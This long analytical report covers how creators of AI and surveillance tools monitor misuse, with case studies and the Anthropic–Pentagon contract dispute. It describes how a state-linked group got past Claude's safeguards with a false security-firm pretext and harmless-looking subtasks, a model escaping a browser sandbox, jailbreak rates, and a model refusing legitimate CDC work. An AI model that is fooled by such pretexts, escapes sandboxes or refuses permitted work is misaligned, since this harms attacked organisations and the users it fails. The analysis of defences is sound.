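Prosecutors do not seem eager to bring charges in these cases. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build AI models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). None of the companies in these cases appears to have done that. Other lawyers and officials interviewed for the article suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could treat agents' break-ins as an unfair or deceptive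 practice, or that Congress or the states should act.

Negligence is the more promising claim for a victim because it does not require intent. The victim would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and every new incident makes the next one easier to foresee. OpenAI's own report would help, because it records the warnings and what staff did about them. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares a careless laboratory to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. But under the common law, someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal is generally liable for the harm it does even if they locked the cage. If courts or legislators applied the same rule to hacking agents, a victim would not have to prove carelessness, but companies might run fewer of the tests that reveal what their models can do.

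No court has yet decided how to establish intent when an AI system breaks in without a person directing it. On 5 August a US appeals court held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the AI company Perplexity's agents had broken the Act by entering customers' accounts. The Indian Express notes that those agents were working for the customers, so the ruling gives little guidance about agents that act without a person's direction. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he does not plan to sue OpenAI, so the best-documented case may never lead to a ruling.

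## What should creators monitor, and what has their monitoring caught?

A lawsuit comes after the damage, so it matters whether creators can notice trouble early. A creator that has sold a tool has to monitor how others use it, unlike a company that tests its own agents. Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act deal mainly with faults and serious incidents, so a creator that also wants to find deliberate misuse needs a broader programme, roughly as follows.

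| Step | Harm it addresses | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vet customers and grade their access | Criminals or abusive agencies buying the tool; untrained staff using its most powerful functions | Who the customer is, its legal powers, its purpose and its record |
| Write permitted uses and grounds for termination into the contract | Disputes over what the creator allowed; a creator that cannot leave | The planned uses, the law that applies and a named official who answers for them |
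| Log every use | Abuse that nobody can trace afterwards | User, time, target, purpose, case number and who authorised it |
| Flag suspicious use for a person to review | Abuse that goes on for months because nobody reads the logs | Patterns of use, working hours and case records |
| Track accuracy in the field by demographic group | Wrong matches, especially if they fall mostly on one group | How each alert turned out, and whom it concerned |
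| Take complaints from outsiders | Harm that the operator hides or has not noticed | A date, a place or a plate that staff can look up in the log |
| Suspend, notify and publish | Continuing abuse, victims who never find out, and the same fault elsewhere | Evidence from the earlier steps and a way to reach the victim |

### One plate search, from sale to suspension

Suppose a police officer wants to know where his former partner spends her evenings. He types her number plate into his department's plate-reader system and gets a list of every camera her car has passed in the last month.

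Vetting customers does little to prevent private searches by officers, because the customer is a lawful police department with good reasons to buy the tool. Limiting access by role within the department does more. The creator could let any officer check whether a car is on the stolen list, but show a month of its movements only to trained investigators. The contract should explicitly forbid private searches and state the consequences. A clause that permits termination for "misuse" leaves room for dispute over whether one officer's conduct counts as the department's. A clearer clause would let the creator suspend the whole department if it has not investigated a flagged search within, say, 30 days.

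The system logs his name, the time, the plate and the false reason he gives. A case number is harder to invent if the software looks it up in the department's records and checks that the case involves that car. The system could also require the name of a supervisor who approved the search, but requiring approval for every search would bring back approval fatigue.

An officer's first improper search for a license plate looks like thousands of others. By the thirtieth search for the same plate, with many made outside his working hours, software can flag the pattern. But a detective looking for a murder suspect also searches for one car repeatedly. Suppose officers make 10,000 searches a month, 20 of them improper, and the software flags 80% of the improper searches and 1% of the proper ones. It would flag 16 improper searches and about 100 proper ones, so only about one flag in seven would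 be a real abuse. Someone has to read the case files to tell them apart, and that person shouldn't be a friend of the officer.

Tracking accuracy would not catch him, because the cameras read her plate correctly. It is meant to catch misread plates, which can send armed police after a stranger. The creator learns of these mistakes only if police report how each stop ended. The figures should include the race and sex of drivers whom police wrongly stopped, as well as which states' plates the software misreads.

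If a police officer uses the tool to track his former partner's car, she may be the first to notice, because he keeps turning up where she is. One of his colleagues could end up handling her complaint to the department, so the creator needs its own channel for complaints from people who are not its customers. The creator should require her to prove that the car is hers, or a drug dealer could use the same channel to find out whether police are looking for him.

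If her complaint holds up, the creator or the department should lock his account while the department investigates. Somebody should also tell her what he searched for, because she may need a court order or a new address. Publishing the number of confirmed abuses, without names, would help other towns decide whether to buy the system.

### Who noticed first in five cases

Companies have tried parts of this programme. In two of the five cases below, the creator was the first to find the problem.

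| Case | Who found it |
|---|---|
| Police officers misusing Flock Safety's plate readers | Often victims or police departments after a complaint; since April 2026, also departments using Flock's audit tool |
| Errors and uneven results in Essex Police's face recognition | The operator, and researchers it commissioned; a campaign group had already warned about the lack of checks |
| Spies using Anthropic's Claude to break into organisations | The creator |
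| The hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | The creator, in tests before release |
| An Israeli military unit's use of Microsoft's cloud | Journalists |

### Flock Safety's plate readers

Flock Safety runs a network of license plate cameras that thousands of American police agencies can search. Jacobs, in *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras*, cites a Washington Post review that found at least 50 officers accused of or charged with misusing plate readers, often to track women they knew. The officers used Flock's system in 46 of those cases. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents, but it includes wrongful stops as well as stalking. Ingraham compiled it for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over the cameras.

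A case in Haines City, Florida, closely resembles that of the imaginary officer. According to FOX 13's *Flock adds new guardrails*, investigators allege that police officer Christopher Goodson searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times between September 2024 and June 2026, about once a day. He allegedly gave reasons such as "Drugs/Narcotics", although she was not under criminal investigation. He reportedly told investigators that he wanted to know where his children were.

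Flock's system logs searches like these, but Jacobs notes that departments typically read the logs only after someone complains or an investigation begins.

In June 2025, Flock Safety introduced a filter that withheld Illinois camera data if the reason an officer typed for a search suggested a purpose that Illinois law forbids, such as tracking someone who had sought an abortion (Flock Safety, 2025). Officers soon found that they could enter "investigation" or even "hehehe", according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026). In December, the company began requiring users to choose an offence from a menu (Colwell, *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*). The menu makes the records easier to sort, but the ACLU points out that it also gives officers a list of acceptable answers.

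A more promising tool, Audit Assistance, followed in April 2026. It looks for unusual patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or searches by someone off duty, and alerts an administrator in the police department. That August, the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees whom it accused of searching for friends and relatives and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. The department said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's tool (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Here the operator used the creator's software to find the misuse, which is probably how the fourth step should work.

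Other Georgia cases are weaker evidence for the tool. AJC's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) reports that audits led DeKalb County to suspend eight police employees and exposed a dispatch supervisor in Conyers, but it does not attribute either discovery to Flock's software. In Effingham County, a former sheriff's employee allegedly used his old department's system more than 60 times in three weeks after moving to another job. Closing his account the day he left would have prevented that without pattern analysis.

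Flock Safety's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Tool Identifies Misuse Across Multiple Cases* (2026) credits the tool with arrests and firings across the country but gives no number. As the ACLU argues, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of offenders or 5% without knowing how many offenders there are.

Police Magazine describes the tool as looking for patterns outside an agency's typical activity, so it is also unlikely to flag questionable searches that an agency runs routinely. EFF, a digital rights group, found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, over half of all their searches between January 2025 and March 2026. The school system defends the searches as a way to prevent fraud, so a contract would have to specify whether they are allowed.

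Flock's approach also relies on the police to review themselves. In another Georgia case that Jacobs describes, a police chief searched for a woman's car hundreds of times over more than a year. The administrator who gets an alert about a chief may well be his subordinate. The department in McDonough reviewed 32 flagged searches and declared all of them legitimate without explaining why they had been flagged, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *No misuse of Flock cameras in McDonough, audit reveals*. The searches may all have been legitimate, since most flags are probably innocent, but a department that excused its officers would report the same result. Drawing on its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice (2026) adds that audits achieve little when too few people are assigned to them.

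In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), announced in August that all police customers must use Audit Assistance by the end of the year. Langley wrote that a little over a third of customers had adopted it voluntarily. Case codes will also become compulsory, with an emergency bypass that triggers a review. The software will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them. This could stop a stalker within days, but it could also lock out a detective searching for a kidnapper at night, when no administrator is available. Langley mentions an emergency bypass only for the case codes.

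Flock is also cutting its default retention of plate records from 30 days to seven, so even if nobody detects the abuse, a stalker would see a week of a woman's movements instead of a month. But existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them. None of the announced changes requires anyone to tell a person that an officer tracked her.

Langley also claims fewer than nine "human-reported" errors per million alerts. That figure leaves out unreported mistakes, including those an officer noticed but did not report.

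Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice told Rankin and Lauer that the real problem is that police decide for themselves whom to search for, and that they should need a judge's warrant. Someone outside the police would then have to approve each search in advance, whereas an audit can only check it afterwards. Getting a warrant would be slow when a child is missing, though the law could make an exception for emergencies. Monitoring would still be necessary, because an officer willing to invent a drugs case might also invent an emergency.

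### Essex Police and Corsight

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024, with an algorithm from Corsight. Tony Porter, who works for Corsight, had argued that suppliers should investigate their customers, but Essex Police also needed to investigate Corsight.

*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the superintendent who authorises the deployments, reports that the force obtained two American government tests from 2022 through the supplier. It also reports that the force ran its own trial in July 2024, with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. Campaigners at Big Brother Watch are therefore going too far when they accuse the force of taking Corsight's claims at face value and using a system it "had not even tested". But the trial was small and produced no false alerts, so it could not reveal much about differences between groups.

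The first known false alert came in October 2024, after staff had loaded a thumbnail photograph of a wanted person. Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such poor images, but on 18 August 2025 the system accepted an image of only 1.9 kilobytes and matched it to the wrong person. Two more false alerts followed within eight days, and the force paused its deployments on 26 August.

Corsight then raised the minimum face size to 100 pixels for watchlist images and 60 for faces on camera. These changes could prevent a repeat of the first August error but might not have prevented the last. In that case, the watchlist picture was a large file showing a missing child in profile, and the system scored the match 75, far above the threshold of 55.

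The other problem was uneven accuracy. In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past the cameras. They found that the system recognised Black people on the watchlist more often than white people, by about ten in every hundred, and men more often than women. They found no such difference in false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory tested the same software on footage from 2022 and found no statistically significant difference between groups at Essex's threshold. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports that the system found just over half of the watchlisted people in the Cambridge study and 89% in the laboratory's.

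Conditions may explain some of this, since the laboratory's own results varied from 84% at one London site to 93% at another. Records from real deployments don't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised, so measuring misses requires a staged test in which the researchers know who is there. Essex Police's *LFR Understanding the Results* (2026) confirms that the force, the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council jointly commissioned both studies.

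Even the count of false alerts is less informative than it looks. By February 2026 Essex had scanned about 2.59 million faces and recorded four false alerts. The laboratory measured one false alert per 5,700 people with a watchlist of 18,000. Essex's lists average 2,000, so if false alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list, Essex should have recorded about 50. Conditions on the street may have been easier than in the laboratory, or the cameras may have counted the same people repeatedly. The force may also count only errors that led officers to approach somebody, which is how Jennings describes the first false alert. If so, a creator that relied on the customer's count would miss the errors that staff rejected on screen.

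Essex says Corsight has changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity, but gives no figures. Deployments resumed in April 2026, and Corsight has since announced 57 arrests and no false matches in 353,000 scans. At the earlier rate, that many scans would produce about half a false alert on average, so a clean record was more likely than not even without any improvement. Biometric Update attributes the pause to an ICO audit, but the ICO says the force had paused before the audit because of accuracy and bias risks.

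Essex therefore took the fifth and seventh steps reasonably seriously but was slow to publish. Wilding and Booth note in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that the public learned of the pause from the ICO, which published its findings in March 2026, nearly seven months after the last deployment. The force now plans quarterly reviews of alerts and interventions by age, sex and ethnicity.

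### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected what it says was a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

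The group told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless on its own, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, but the spies kept people involved in the main decisions. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

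Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. At the peak, the agent made several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and shared information with the authorities.

By then, the operators had already used Claude to search one technology company's databases and extract information. Anthropic's example of such an operation includes copying password data and creating a hidden account for later access. The group also seems to have passed its access to other teams. Banning its Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' networks, so the warnings to victims were at least as important as the bans. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot tell how long it went unnoticed.

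This is one company's account of its own success, and it contains no technical details, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could use to check it. Still, it includes some unflattering facts, such as how easily a false job description got past the model's training. Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Vetting might have stopped the GTG-1002 campaign earlier, because a model can't tell from a chat whether someone works for a security firm. Checking a company's registration, its staff and the target's consent would make that claim harder to fake, but it would also burden honest testers, and a state could still set up a convincing front company. GTG-1002 was not an isolated case, as a catalogue of security reports lists 37 group names under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026.

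### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted access to Astra before anyone outside the company could misuse it. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

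OpenAI therefore planned to release the model widely but open access to its most advanced cyber functions in stages. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name them, so outsiders can't judge how well it chose. An earlier scheme, described in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, forbids even approved users to steal data, deploy malware or test systems without permission.

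For everyone else, the model and separate monitoring software are supposed to block harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance in OpenAI's evaluation, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the attempts got through. If an attacker's tries succeeded independently at that rate, eight of them would give a better than even chance of at least one success:

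1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures should draw attention to the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors a longer stretch of their activity. The GTG-1002 case is a good argument for reviewing activity over a longer period, since the individual requests looked harmless.

Other software checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safety work was meant to address both malicious users and a model that acts without permission. OpenAI accepts that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence. In ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, a user may be able to review the paused action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's developer interface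 simply stops. A hospital that built an automatic defence on that interface would need a plan for when this happens.

So far, these limits are evidence of caution. Outsiders can't judge whether they prevent misuse unless OpenAI publishes how many abusive accounts it caught, what those accounts had done before they were caught, and how many legitimate users it blocked.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

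On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure is a general-purpose service, but the unit used it and some of Microsoft's AI services for surveillance.

Microsoft (2025) responded on 15 August by opening a formal review with an outside law firm, and said that its terms prohibit such use. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it told employees that it had disabled specific storage and AI services for the unit. In May, after an earlier review, the company had reported finding no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

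Microsoft did not look at the stored calls during its investigation. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith, the company's president, writes that privacy commitments prevented it from reading the customer's content, so reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanks the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

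Billing data can show that a customer stores far more than expected, but not whether the files are satellite pictures or strangers' phone calls. Microsoft needed someone who knew what the files contained to tell it, and the contract then gave it grounds to act. Of the five cases, this one best supports taking complaints from outsiders, although it took a newspaper investigation to get Microsoft's attention, and a person whose calls were in the archive would have found that much harder.

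Microsoft's withdrawal may only have moved the surveillance to another supplier. According to a Guardian extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper, and EFF says Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information either. Suppliers who leave one by one can make surveillance more expensive, but they can't end it while another is willing to sell. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) treated the withdrawal as important, and the organization joined other rights groups in pressing Microsoft to avoid contributing to further abuses.

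### What creators cannot see

Some creators publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. The creator then has no usage logs to check or accounts to close. A licence can forbid hacking, but the creator will rarely learn of a breach. A user with some technical skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. If GTG-1002 had used a downloaded model, no creator would have seen the requests. The creator's main control is the decision to publish, so it has to complete its testing before release instead of continuing it afterwards. Companies that rent out computers could monitor some of the people running such models, but not those who use their own hardware.

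This weakens the case for monitoring hosted models but does not defeat it. GTG-1002 chose a hosted model from an American company despite the risk that the company would notice, presumably because the best hosted models offered something that the free ones did not. As long as that remains true, monitoring hosted models will catch some capable attackers.

The creator can see almost as little when its tool runs on the customer's own network. The software can keep logs there, but the customer decides whether to send them. On a classified network, most of the creator's staff may not be allowed to know what the tool is for. Engineers with security clearance might find out but be forbidden to tell the colleagues who decide whether to end the contract. The wording of the contract then matters more, which helps explain why Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over theirs.

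Microsoft found that confidentiality limits monitoring even on a creator's own servers. There is good reason for this limit, because reading customers' files is itself surveillance. A creator can offer strict confidentiality or close supervision of how customers use its tool, but it has to tell customers which one they are buying.

The remaining difficulty is that creators earn their income from the people they monitor. Flock's customers are largely police departments, and a supplier known for getting officers arrested could lose sales to a rival that monitors its customers less closely. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore has a reason to approve testers as well as a reason to vet them.

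Public anger can push the other way. Rankin and Lauer cite a campaigners' tracker listing more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions that had cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off cameras since the start of 2026. Flock made its audit tool compulsory in August 2026, the same month as the Washington Post's investigation. The company had already admitted, in Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), to inaccurate public statements about pilot projects with federal agencies, and had promised to label federal users separately and keep them out of statewide and nationwide searches. This suggests that commercial pressure improves monitoring mostly after somebody else has exposed a failure.

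### Independent audits and logs that protect privacy

An outside auditor doesn't depend on police contracts, at least if the supplier doesn't choose and pay it. Several companies and forces in these cases have tried some form of outside review. Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to review its defences, but a system that is safe from hackers can still be easy for officers to abuse. Essex commissioned accuracy tests. The ICO has audited how forces manage face recognition, and the Home Office promises an independent watchdog for police technology in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). None of these has measured what share of deliberate misuse a creator's monitoring catches.

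Flock could start by having an independent evaluator run Audit Assistance on the old logs of officers whose misuse came to light in other ways, such as a victim's complaint, and count how many the software would have flagged, and how soon. If it flagged 40 of 50, its true catch rate for such cases would probably lie between about two-thirds and nine-tenths. This would overstate how well it catches misuse in general, because officers who search hundreds of times are both easier to flag and more likely to get caught. To test subtler abuse, an inspector could plant improper searches for a consenting colleague's car, as airports insert false weapons into X-ray images. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* points out that many of Flock's new features depend on customers enforcing them, so the test should also check whether the department's administrator acts on the alert.

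Publishing search records is a cheaper form of outside review. EFF found the school searches in Buford by reading the stated reasons, without pattern-finding software. Langley says more than 1,500 agencies publish a page with their policies and search activity, and he encourages the rest to do so, but Flock does not require it. Published records are a poor way to detect stalking, because the stated reasons are false and publishing the license plates would expose the victims.

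Cryptography could let an auditor find repeated searches for a license plate without seeing the plate. The log would replace each plate with a code from a hash function, which always gives the same code for the same text. A hash alone would not protect the plate, because there are only about 78 billion combinations of seven letters and digits, and a fast computer could hash them all within minutes to find the match. If the calculation also uses a secret key held by an independent inspector, anyone without the key can see that one officer searched for the same car 30 times, but not which car it was. The inspector could identify the car if the pattern looked bad enough. Each log entry can also include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that someone outside the department who keeps a copy of the latest code can detect a deleted entry.

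The second technique has long been used elsewhere. Web browsers rely on public logs of this general kind, called Certificate Transparency, to expose false website certificates. For AI use, Anthropic described a system called Clio in 2024, in which a model summarises and groups conversations so that staff can study patterns without reading individual chats. Clio helped the company find a network of accounts producing spam, although no single conversation had broken the rules. Because the company's own software must still process every conversation, Clio would not satisfy a customer who wants the creator to see nothing.

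Flock's August announcement includes neither technique. Keyed codes would be of limited use inside its service, because its servers need the real plate to run the search. They would be more useful for sending records to an outside inspector, or for a face search tool on a police force's own network, where the creator currently cannot see how the tool is used. The force would have to agree to run the logging software and let somebody check that it is switched on. A person running a downloaded model can delete the logging software.

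## Who sets the limits when the customer is a government?

In 2026 Anthropic fought the US Department of Defense over contract terms, though it had no way to check whether the department obeyed them. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024 and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputed.

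On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened otherwise to declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. In early March the department issued two formal supply chain risk designations, each under a different statute.

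### What could Anthropic control on government networks?

A supplier can forbid a use in its contract, train the model to refuse it, or watch what the customer does and step in. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The seriousness of that charge depends on which of these powers Anthropic had.

| Power | Ordinary commercial Claude | Claude on the department's networks |
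|---|---|---|
| Forbid a use by contract | Yes | Yes, including the two disputed uses |
| Train the model to refuse | Yes | Before delivery only |
| Watch use and step in | Yes; software detects harmful activity and can sometimes block it | No |

On the government version, monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company also could not read the prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Each new version replaced the old one completely, and the department and its cloud suppliers tested it before anyone used it.

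If officials had broken the contract, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from a newspaper, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit, and it could not have switched anything off. Most officials and contractors follow terms they have signed, and their lawyers warn them when they don't, so the contract would still have had some effect, though far less than a veto.

Training is harder to classify. A model trained to decline dangerous requests may also decline legitimate ones that resemble them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. In her order, Judge Rita Lin described the two disputed limits as purely contractual and said Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply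 Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court that later ruled for the department stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". These descriptions are compatible if training gives a model general tendencies but doesn't let the company choose which operations to obstruct. Those tendencies can still disrupt an operation without anyone at the company intending it.

The department also alleged that Anthropic had wanted something closer to a real veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 2025 meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. The company may have meant the offer as flexibility, since a flat ban allows no exceptions.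 But an officer with minutes to act would have to wait for the company's answer, and its executives would be judging a particular operation, two problems that a fixed rule published in advance avoids.

### The case for "all lawful uses"

Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, and Congress can question the officials who bought it, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to one becoming embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

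The restrictions are also vague in borderline cases. Suppose an analyst searches ten million phone records for the contacts of one suspected terrorist. One lawyer could call that a targeted search and another mass surveillance. If the contract forbids mass surveillance, the supplier's interpretation matters, and the department may discover at a bad moment that the supplier disagrees with it. Something similar had already happened when an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection, but the episode left the department unsure what its supplier would accept. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander would also need to know which model each tool used.

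The tool could also fail when it is needed. A warship facing 40 drones may have no time for a person to approve each shot, and a model trained to be wary of choosing targets might respond too slowly. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* quotes the court's concern about the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

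The department weakened its case by denying that it wanted either use. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the restrictions would have had little immediate effect on its work. A buyer may still reasonably refuse to give up a lawful option that it might need later. That would be a reason to choose another supplier, but the department went much further.

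### The case for refusing two uses

Amodei told the department in January that Anthropic's proposed limits were based on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the department ran its operations. This applies the argument from a creator's knowledge to weapons. In his public statement of 26 February, he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, so this objection could stop applying as models improve.

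Rare targets make the problem worse, as they do in face matching. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. If it recognises 90% of the launchers and mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers, it selects 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. A person with separate information, such as a report from observers on the ground, could correct many of those mistakes, but not if the weapon fires automatically on the system's output.

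Two of the appeal judges unintentionally supported this argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They offered this as a reason for the department to be wary of Claude, but it is at least as good a reason not to let such a model choose whom to kill.

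The department can reply that it tests weapons before using them and knows far more about combat than Anthropic does. That is fair, and it suggests that the two sides should have settled the reliability question with tests whose results both could examine. The surveillance objection is different because better models would increase the danger.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can buy some records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant. One record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine billions of them. A language model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone, including which church, clinic or protest they went to. Much of this might be legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Parnell's statement that mass surveillance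 is illegal is therefore only partly reassuring, because its meaning depends on what he counts as surveillance.

This objection rests on political values as much as on engineering, as Anthropic acknowledged when it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The company has no electoral mandate to protect Americans' privacy, but it doesn't need one to decline work, just as a printer doesn't need one to turn down a customer. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Even AFPI accepts that a company may decline, so the disagreement is about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses.

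Declining is a weaker defence when nobody else can do the job, because the only supplier's refusal limits what the whole government can do. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but also that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By his account, then, Anthropic could not have stopped the department from doing anything.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

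When the dispute began, the department already had a policy on autonomous weapons, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

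The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States explained in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The judgement may be about where, when and why to use the weapon rather than about each target. For example, a commander might launch a drone to circle over a stretch of desert for an hour and attack any enemy radar that switches on. She has considered the area, the time limit, the type of target and the risk to civilians, but nobody approves the attack on a particular radar or can stop it if the drone loses its radio link. This arrangement may satisfy the directive even though a human is out of the loop for the strike.

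Parnell and Anthropic may therefore have been talking about different things. A weapon like this drone has "human involvement" because a commander launched it, but it selects and attacks its own targets. The EU's rule for face recognition is stricter on this point, since it generally requires two people to confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

The directive has other safeguards. Weapons must go through realistic testing, and senior officials must approve most new autonomous ones before development and again before use. Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt, such as those that shoot down missiles arriving too fast or in too great a number for a person to decide on each one. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic's limit, helps apply the department's own as under secretary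 for research and engineering, one of the officials who approve development.

The directive has a further gap for security tools because it does not cover cyber capabilities. An agent that disables an enemy's power station by breaking into its computers is outside these rules, even if the blackout shuts down a hospital.

### What rivals accepted

Hegseth ordered officials in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. xAI reportedly accepted that standard for classified work. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day the government broke with Anthropic, and published some of the terms.

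Those terms allow use for all lawful purposes but bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Read alone, the clause mostly repeats the department's existing obligations, and because Directive 3000.09 does not require approval of each strike, the clause could allow the drone over the desert. OpenAI says the agreement holds the department to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not change the contract. A few days later the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" matters because a search aimed at foreigners can also collect many Americans' messages.

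OpenAI conceded the contract's basic principle but says it kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models run only in the cloud, it operates its own safety software, and some of its staff have the security clearances to monitor the system's performance. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach. Amodei reportedly called the agreed safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to employees, but he was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the customer. Outsiders can't check either company's account.

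If a model that might refuse a request endangers operations, as the department argues, then OpenAI's safety software does too. The department accepted that software anyway, which suggests that it objected to Anthropic more because of who had the final say than because of the risk of a refusal.

### Two statutes and two rulings

| | Ruling for Anthropic | Ruling for the department |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
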